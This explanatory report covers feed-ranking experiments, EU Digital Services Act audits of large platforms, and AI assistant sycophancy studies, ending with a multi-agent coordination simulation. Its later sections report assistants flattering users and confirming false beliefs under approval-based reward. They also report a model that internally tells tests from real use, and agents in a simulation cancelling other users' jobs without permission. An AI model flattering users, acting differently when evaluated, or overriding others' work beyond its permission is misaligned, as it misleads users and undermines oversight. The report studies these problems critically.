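Randomising individuals is the standard way to separate cause from coincidence, but it assumes that one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else. Let Y(a, b) be a person's average polarisation when that person has feed a and everyone else has feed b, where 0 means the current ranking and 1 means a new one. An experiment on a few thousand people among millions estimates Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). A platform that changed the ranking for everyone would cause a larger or smaller change:

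Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

The last bracketed term is the effect on one person of everyone else getting the new feed too. No amount of data from the small experiment is enough to estimate it.

Creators are probably the most important part of the missing effect. A politician or comedian with a million followers has no reason to change style because 9,386 people see a different ranking. If the whole platform stopped rewarding insults, creators who depend on attention would have to post something else. Friends matter too, because a person who sees fewer hostile posts has fewer to pass on. The network also changes over years, as people follow new accounts, newcomers learn what gets attention, and some users leave.

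The same problem affects the audit of Twitter. The chronological feed contained tweets by people who had spent years learning what the engagement ranking rewards, and that ranking had led participants to some of the accounts they followed. If the ranking had already made ordinary tweets angrier, the difference between the two feeds understates the ranking's full effect.

Stray and colleagues expect a new ranking to have larger effects if a platform adopts it for everyone, because less polarised users share less polarising content and creators would adapt. They also could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. These are good reasons to think 0.027 is too low, but gaming could make the effect smaller. In the experiment, nobody wrote posts to raise the scores that software gave them for compassion or reasoning. If those scores decided which posts reached an audience,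 creators would learn which phrases raise them, and some would find polite ways to be just as divisive.

### Designs that could measure the wider effects

One solution is to randomise separate feeds, each with its own users, instead of individual people. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site on which each visitor's clicks changed the order of articles for later visitors. They ran 24 separate lists with 1,534 people. In half of the lists, each click added one point and everyone's clicks counted equally. In the other half, a like or share added 100 points, and people on the left, centre and right each had a ranking based only on their own group's choices.

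People with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30 to 40 percent for moderates and centrists. The articles they favoured therefore rose in the ranking, which made moderates more likely to click on them. For right-leaning visitors, the average far-right article moved from about eighth place out of ten to third. Clicks on far-left or far-right articles that matched the visitor's own side rose by about 20 percent.

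The study tracked articles' popularity and did not measure attitudes, and its visitors had no friends or creators to react to. It also changed personalisation and the reward for likes at the same time. In simulations, personalisation had more effect than the reward on how much the two sides' reading differed. Each topic and version had only three lists, too few for a significant result when each list counts as one observation.

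A platform could apply the same principle on a large scale by dividing its users into communities with few links between them, such as towns or language groups, and randomly choosing which ones get a new ranking. Friends would then mostly have the same ranking. If the platform also varied the share of users with the new ranking across communities, it could estimate how much each person's feed affects others.

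The price is a far larger sample, because members of a community resemble each other and so add less information than the same number of unrelated people. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the size of each community and r is the correlation between its members. With communities of 1,000 people and a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is about 11. The 43,000 people needed to detect an effect of 0.027 become about 470,000, in some 470 communities. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, so it could have run such an experiment easily. Outside researchers with a browser extension could not.

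Communities would still follow the same national politicians and celebrities. To measure how creators respond, a platform could randomly choose creators, reduce the reach of their hostile posts, and record what they post over the following year. This would work best for creators who don't compete for the same viewers. To measure the slow effects of following accounts, it could assign new users to different rankings on the day they join and track them for several years. Launching a ranking country by country in random order would come closest to measuring all these effects at once, but with so few countries, a single election could obscure the result.

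### Whether a small average effect matters

Stray and colleagues point out that the gap between Americans' feelings toward their own party and the other party has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of growth. Other ways of reducing polarisation have larger effects, averaging 5.4 degrees in one review, but most involve a single session whose benefits may fade. A platform can change its ranking for every user at once and keep the change in place.

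The number of people affected can also be large. If polarisation follows a normal distribution and everyone's score falls by 0.027 standard deviations, the share of people above the previous cutoff for the most polarised 5 percent drops to about 4.7 percent. Among 231 million users, that means more than 600,000 fewer people above the cutoff.

But that total makes the effect look larger than it is. Each of those people changed by the same 0.027 standard deviations as everyone else, and they crossed the line only because they were already close to it. The comparison with past growth also exaggerates the effect. A new ranking would lower polarisation once, and if the other causes kept adding 0.6 degrees a year, the gap would return to its original size in two and a half years.

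A small shift in feelings matters mainly if it leads to something else, and the evidence that it does is weak. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for political violence or on empathy with the other side, although trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Researchers also disagree about whether affective polarisation weakens support for democracy. Users' experience got worse by more standard deviations than polarisation improved.

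The case for adoption is strongest for the ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant decline in users' experience. A platform could reasonably adopt it on that evidence, since the change is easy to make and reverse. The platform could launch it one community at a time to find out how it affects everyone else.

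## The EU's audits of systemic risk on large platforms

Outside researchers can test a feed's wider effects only with volunteers or with a platform's help. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to study those effects themselves. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU must assess the harm their services could do to society, take steps to reduce it, and hire an auditor to check their work every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

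### What the law requires

Article 34 of the DSA requires each company to assess its "systemic risks" once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, health and minors. These are aggregate effects, because they can arise even if no single post breaks a rule. The company must consider how the design of its recommender system, the software that selects what users see, influences each risk.

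Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that, for a feed that repeats harmful themes, "effective" has to refer to outcomes, meaning how often and for how long users still get such videos.

Under Article 37, the company chooses and pays an independent auditor, who gives a positive, "positive with comments" or negative opinion on whether the company complies with each duty. Where an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company publishes the report.

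Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets rules for carrying out the audits. Auditors must analyse whether the company assessed its risks diligently and whether its measures are effective. If they have reasonable doubts, they must run tests, including tests of algorithms. The regulation requires relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but sets no thresholds.

An auditor can interpret this job narrowly or broadly. A narrow audit checks that the company followed a sensible procedure for assessing risk, which is a compliance audit. A broad one also checks whether the company identified the right risks and whether its measures work, which is close to a performance audit and needs evidence about users. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, favours the broad reading because Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance itself, not just the steps a company took towards it.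 He accepts that the delegated regulation is ambiguous, since most of its detail concerns how the company assessed risk.

### How auditors checked the platforms

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the audited companies published in late 2024. The audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than past financial accounts. Under this standard, auditors inspect documents and systems, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview people, get confirmation from third parties, and repeat a procedure independently. These methods can establish that a control exists and works on the day of the check. An accounting approval procedure that works that day will usually keep working, but a feed keeps changing as it learns from new data.

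*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares EY's first reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's report on TikTok. It covers specific duties on feeds and advertising, not Articles 34 and 35. The auditors checked these duties in different ways, even though the duties are the same for every platform.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
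| Let users change how the feed ranks content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users known "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, so age checks went unexamined |
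| Target no ads by profiling people on sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocked ads with prohibited keywords |

EY used different methods for YouTube and for Meta's two platforms, so the variation doesn't come only from differences between audit firms. Some of it comes from the platforms, because YouTube restricts a menu while TikTok filters keywords, and an auditor has to test whichever control exists. But none of the three advertising checks would reveal an advertiser who reached people with an illness by targeting harmless-looking interests those people share. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

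The companies also supplied many of the standards they were audited against. Holznagel found that EY's report on Facebook used the wording of the law as its criteria, and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. For example, one part of the law requires decisions "without undue delay", which Meta defines as within 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no legal interpretation. An auditor who works this way can find that a company failed to meet its own definition, but not that the definition is too generous.

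EY checked YouTube's assessment of systemic risk by inspecting the scoring criteria and the reasons for each risk's probability and severity. It doesn't seem to have made its own estimate of either. EY also declined to give any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. Auditors have a legal right to all relevant data, including data on algorithms, so these firms chose not to use the strongest evidence available to them.

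### Opinions on systemic risk

In 2024, every audit report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that only X received a negative opinion on Articles 34 and 35. Most of the other opinions on these articles were positive or positive with comments, and the comments were mainly about paperwork, such as clearer policies on when to do an extra risk assessment.

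Auditors were therefore willing to give their clients negative opinions, but mostly on duties they could check against a record. In the 2025 reports, Article 16(5) drew the most negative opinions, which KPMG counted in 43 percent of reports. It requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about content those people reported and how to contest the decision. An auditor can check the date on a notice, but there is no agreed standard for how much repeated content about self-harm is too much.

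The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the main parts of Articles 34 and 35. They explained that the Commission was already investigating and might have evidence they had not seen. Albert traces this practice to guidance from an industry coalition, the European Contact Group, and suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows the practice. The auditors' explanation is also weak, because an auditor can report what its own evidence shows and mention that an investigation is under way.

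X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X's policy is to leave more borderline posts online but limit their spread. The company had counted this only as a protection, although leaving the posts up can also increase risk. X refused to implement FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation among its reasons, and then hired BDO, a member of the industry coalition. In 2025 BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

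Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and some EU rules on other audits require it. But X replaced FTI, which had criticised it, with an auditor that could be expected to stay silent, given its industry's guidance. Even FTI only criticised whether X had analysed its risks, and did not measure those risks itself.

In the 2025 round, 19 services received negative opinions and only Stripchat received a fully positive one. Those totals cover every duty in the law, so they are not evidence that auditors had become stricter about systemic risk.

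### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

The Commission began investigating TikTok in February 2024 and Meta that spring. Because KPMG and EY then gave no opinion on the companies' main risk duties, the Commission's later findings can't be compared with an auditor's view. All the findings are preliminary, so the companies can still inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides.

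On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. In the Commission's preliminary view, users could also easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools, and parents needed time and skill to set up its parental controls.

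Night use and app openings are useful to an auditor because a platform can record both for all its users. They are also better signs of compulsive use than total viewing time, since a long session on a Saturday afternoon may be a free choice. A sharp rise in use by 14-year-olds after midnight would give an auditor a clear reason to investigate, though neither measure is proof of harm.

The Commission reached similar conclusions about Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. The Romanian outlet Capital reports in *Comisia Europeană* that, according to the Commission, Meta had not considered the available information on minors' use at night, or how formats such as reels and stories might lead to excessive use. The Commission also concluded that teenagers could easily dismiss Meta's time limits, even those on by default.

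The findings of 6 November concern what the Commission calls TikTok's "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* summarises the problems the Commission identified. TikTok's system treats repeated watching as a sign of interest and gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express wish to see less of something. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change what appears, and TikTok's measures to vary the feed don't sufficiently reduce repetition.

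Suppose a feed scores each video by its predicted watch time in seconds, and subtracts 5 points if the user has pressed "not interested" on similar videos. If a user has pressed it on weight-loss videos, another one with a predicted watch time of 20 seconds scores 15, and still ranks above a cooking video that scores 12. The button works as its designers intended, but the user keeps getting weight-loss videos.

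### What TikTok counted as evidence

Isola reports that TikTok had acknowledged in its 2025 risk assessment that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" could harm well-being even if every video followed its rules. But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also included dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rated the category's overall risk as medium-high before its safety measures and medium after them. The ratings don't show how much of that risk came from repetition.

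TikTok's evidence for the lower rating of medium also didn't address repetition. It cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, whereas its main measure against repetition spreads out similar videos that don't break its rules. TikTok could remove every prohibited video and still show someone five permitted videos about feeling worthless. Isola adds that TikTok judged its user controls by how many people had adopted them, not by whether they changed what people saw.

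An auditor who checked only whether TikTok had identified a risk, rated it and linked it to a measure could have found that it had done all three. Checking the evidence against the measure would have shown that they did not match, and the auditor would not have needed access to the algorithm.

### Proposed remedies and the companies' replies

The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. Its November proposals specify that TikTok should rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. The proposals for Meta include turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making recommendations less dependent on engagement, as Erkul Dayanç (2026) reports in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook,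 Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*.

Ignoring viewing time would help people who linger on upsetting videos without meaning to ask for more. It would do less for someone who also presses "like" on such videos, because the like would still count as interest. Explicit preferences are a better guide to what users want, but a person with an eating disorder may want weight-loss videos. Regular testing matters most for an audit because it would show whether the other changes had worked.

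TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It called statements in the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said users have "direct and intuitive control" (Engadget, *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*). Meta also disputes the allegations against it. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), a commentary on the Meta case, calls the legal basis for the Commission's demands contestable.

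The Commission says it used TikTok's internal data, published research and interviews with experts. This evidence can support a finding that TikTok assessed a risk badly, which is the issue under Article 34. It is weaker support for the claim that a particular feature harmed users, because research on other people and other apps may not apply to TikTok. The field experiments on feeds ranked for engagement don't settle whether a feature caused harm either, since they mostly measured political attitudes.

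### Fines and open cases

Temu, an online marketplace, is the only company the Commission has fined over a systemic risk assessment. It received a €200 million penalty in May 2026 because it had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). An independent testing organisation had bought products from the site, and the results helped to show that customers were very likely to come across illegal items, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with EUR200m DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026). Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu 200 million under the DSA* adds that Temu hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread such products.

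On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. It counted millions of such ads in the EU, with billions of views. Meta had identified the risk but left its description largely unchanged through four annual assessments, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). An auditor could have spotted this by comparing the four assessments.

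Meta rejects the findings and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*. But the 92 percent is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it would be the same whether Meta missed one million others or 100 million. An ad removed before anyone reported it may also have run for days. To measure how well users are protected, an auditor would need to know how many times people saw scam ads, including the ones Meta never caught.

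Meta settled another part of the case days earlier by promising to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. By 5 December, X was the only other company fined under the DSA, having been fined €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The cases about the design of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook were still open.

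### Tests with simulated accounts

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests in which software imitates users. Auditors choose a question, then create accounts with particular ages, interests and habits. The accounts watch, search or click according to a script, and the auditors record and classify what the platform shows each account. Since the tests run automatically, they can continue for weeks and detect changes that a single inspection would miss. Auditors also don't have to rely on the platform's description of its own system. In an earlier study the researchers cite, TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

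The method suits the dispute over TikTok's "not interested" button. An auditor could train 200 accounts to linger on sad videos, then have half of them press the button on every such video while the other half, the comparison group, carried on as before. If sad videos later made up 36 percent of the first group's feed and 39 percent of the comparison group's, the button would have reduced their share by only 3 percentage points.

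Such tests still need careful design. To find out whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, Solarova and colleagues suggest comparing simulated users aged 14 to 17 with simulated adults aged 18 to 25 over 20 days. The auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors if they don't see significantly fewer ads matching their interests than the adults do.

Under that rule, a platform could fail because the test was too small. Suppose 20 percent of minors' ads and 30 percent of adults' ads match their interests. With 100 ads per group, the difference isn't statistically significant (z = 1.6), so the platform fails. With 1,000 ads per group and the same percentages, the difference is highly significant (z = 5.2), so the platform passes. A platform that passes might still profile minors, just less than adults. A better test would compare minors who watch fitness videos with minors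 who watch gaming videos. If both groups see the same share of fitness ads, their viewing history probably isn't affecting the ads. If the shares differ, the auditor would still have to rule out that the ads were matched to the video on screen.

Simulated accounts have other weaknesses that Solarova and colleagues acknowledge. They are technically demanding, often behave unlike real people and cover only a small part of what users do. Earlier results have also been hard to replicate. And the accounts can't show how common a pattern is, because the auditor decides how they behave. The total extra exposure to harmful videos depends on real users too:

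extra exposure = number of users × share who behave like the simulated accounts × extra videos per account

Suppose a platform has 100 million users, and 1 percent of them linger on sad videos. If simulated accounts that linger on sad videos receive 200 more of them a month than other accounts do, those 1 million users would together see 200 million extra sad videos a month. Auditors can learn only the 200 figure from the simulated accounts. They have to get the 1 percent from the platform's records or from real users who share their data.

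Even an accurate total would measure exposure, not harm. For Temu's products, exposure is a close proxy for harm, because a test purchase can show that a toy is illegal. But a simulated account can't show how a video affects someone's mood, sleep or body image. Real users' records wouldn't be enough on their own either, since people who are already depressed may seek out sad videos, and some may find comfort in them. To estimate the harm, researchers would need a field experiment like those on political hostility, but with questions about sleep and mood.

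## AI assistants that please their users

Social media companies infer what people like from clicks and viewing time. Companies that make AI assistants can also ask users to rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and use the ratings to train their models. But people sometimes approve of an answer just because it agrees with them. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, uses the word "sycophancy" for a model's habit of pleasing users at the expense of truth and usefulness.

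### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its assistant ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

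User approval had entered the model through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In simplified form, the total is

reward = w₁ × primary score + w₂ × user approval

Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer has a primary score of 7 and an approval score of 5, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. The candid answer wins on the primary score alone, but the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4 when the primary score has a weight of 0.7 and the approval score has a weight of 0.3.

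Each change in OpenAI's GPT‑4o update had looked beneficial by itself, including those to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Staff with experience in designing model behaviour also talked to it, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although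 its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

OpenAI went ahead because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor independent check because it relied largely on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. The staff's impressions were more independent, but too vague to outweigh the favourable numbers. A specific test for sycophancy could have measured what made them uneasy.

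OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback before a launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that in October 2025 the company introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which language models grade. Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o had not entirely solved the problem. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

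### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

One way to measure sycophancy is to count how often a model approves of what a user has done or plans to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for 11 models, including GPT-4o. The models sided with the poster, on average, in 51 percent of Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also approved of 47 percent of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

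The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirms users 49 percent more often than humans do, is probably a difference in percentage points. It matches the simple average of 51, 47 and the 48 percent reported for general advice questions, and it can't be a ratio for all the data because human approval of the Reddit posts was zero by design. The rates also leave out answers that didn't explicitly take a side. For general advice, a typical model took a side in only about 885 of 3,027 answers, so a model could get a high score while staying neutral most of the time.

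Another approach is to look at which arguments an assistant offers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message stated which way the user was leaning on a decision. They found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models.

A test that only penalises agreement can make a model too negative. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It also found that the model's internal workings largely distinguish tests from real use. This has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far, but it is a good reason to check real conversations too.

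### A week of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations held on Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had software classify the conversations and never read the originals.

They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In a severe case of the first, an assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. In an example of the last, an assistant writes all of someone's messages to a romantic partner, and the person sends them unchanged.

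A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 percent of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for all three risks and for four factors that might make those risks worse, such as emotional attachment to the AI.

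Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe risk, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three risks, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

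### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to lead to false beliefs. The number of people affected depends on how those conversations are distributed among users.

Suppose a million people each have 300 conversations a year. At a rate of 0.076 percent, 228,000 of those conversations would be severe. If they were spread at random, the chance that a given person had at least one would be

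1 − (1 − 0.00076)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20

so about 200,000 people would be affected. If instead every conversation some people had was severe, only 760 people would be affected. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the study looked at each conversation separately and can't show where. The answer matters for what a company should do, because a few hundred people in constant trouble need direct help, while occasional trouble for 200,000 calls for a change to the model.

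### False positives when the event is rare

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the rare cases it finds. If p is the true share of severe conversations, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged conversations that are severe = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose 400 conversations in a million are severe. A classifier that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.04 percent of the rest would flag 360 severe conversations and 400 others. The total of 760, or 0.076 percent of all conversations, matches the published rate, but more than half of the flagged conversations are not severe.

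The researchers compared the classifier's ratings of 50 conversations with a person's on all seven scales. The ratings were the same 74 percent of the time and within one level 96 percent of the time. That is good agreement for a subjective judgement, but 50 conversations are far too few to detect an error rate of 0.04 percent. Confusion between "moderate" and "severe" could also distort the severe rate without counting as a large error.

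Screening out irrelevant conversations should reduce false alarms, though the team did not measure by how much. Even so, wrongly rating 0.5 percent of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe would produce about 550 false cases, nearly half of the roughly 1,140 reported. Other errors make the published rates too low. In a test on conversations that users had rated, the screening removed about 12 percent of those with moderate or severe potential. Some people who were harmed may also never have returned to tell the assistant. The study is good evidence that severe cases exist and are rare, but 0.076 percent is only a rough estimate.

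If privacy rules allowed it, people could check a random sample of flagged conversations. Checking 300 would be enough to estimate the share of true cases to within about 6 percentage points.

### Approval ratings and the trend

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because the researchers identified many of those cases by users' expressions of regret.

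A company that rewarded thumbs-up ratings could therefore make the problem worse, as OpenAI's update did with sycophancy. Anthropic's training also uses a preference model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each prompt barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model did not favor such answers as much as raw ratings might, but it did little to prevent them.

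The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

This apparent drift may come from a change in the mix of rated conversations. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations, of which 5,000 contain factual or coding mistakes and 100 others are disempowering. If a better model reduces the number with mistakes to 2,000 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 7,000 and the disempowering share rises from 1.0 to 1.4 percent, although there are still only 100 such conversations. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause. Repeating the December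 random sample every few months, with the same classifier, would be a better test for drift.

### Experiments with flattering advice

Experiments can show whether sycophancy changes people, but the result depends on what researchers compare sycophancy with. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who got endorsement felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers more highly and were 13 percent more inclined to use the model again.

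The experiment had no neutral group because the researchers found that people often read neutral answers as approval. It therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much came from criticism making them apologetic.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or using no AI. The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though both groups spent about as much time with other people.

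The researchers attribute the effect to people judging their friends and family against an AI that always seemed to understand them. The gap between how well people felt understood by other humans and by the AI was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Ratings of single conversations would not have shown this downside, because users felt better after talking to the sycophantic AI. The effect on satisfaction is small, and the result was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

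Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten of 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without talking to an AI. The standard AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that it would move those choices further apart.

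This is probably because the AI also gave people useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people's choices together less, but they were still no further apart than without AI.

These results are compatible, because a sycophantic assistant can be worse than a balanced one and still be better than none. To judge an update like OpenAI's, an auditor should compare the new version with the old one. The comparison with no AI matters for deciding whether people should use assistants for a task at all. Investing also differs from a quarrel with a partner, in which the assistant gets only one partner's account.

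The type of task may also explain why the studies disagree about what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles while discussing personal topics, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, so commercial pressure to flatter users is probably strongest in personal advice.

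### One agent per user

Assistants increasingly act for people as well as advising them, so one person's assistant can interfere with another's. Pricing agents can benefit all the sellers who use them at the expense of buyers, but agents that share a limited resource can leave their own users worse off.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge their code before a deadline, urgent patients seeking appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging a joint food order or trip. In 77 scenarios, it compared one agent that served everyone with a group of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The table shows results for two Claude models. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of cases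 in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent acting for everyone met the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

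Separate agents can waste a shared budget. Suppose four jobs each need 50 units of computing and only 100 are available. One agent in charge of everything can finish two jobs, but four agents that each spend 25 units on their own user's job finish none. In the simulation, larger groups scored lower, and their lower scores were strongly associated with spending on unfinished work. Many agents also did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of 16.

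Timing was a common problem in the orders and bookings. The request almost always went to the agent that completed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't received the request when it committed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5 percent fixed by running them again without the block.

An audit's result also depends on which group measure the auditor uses. In the computing simulation, agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher. An auditor who looked only at the total value would count that as an improvement, even though some users lost their work.

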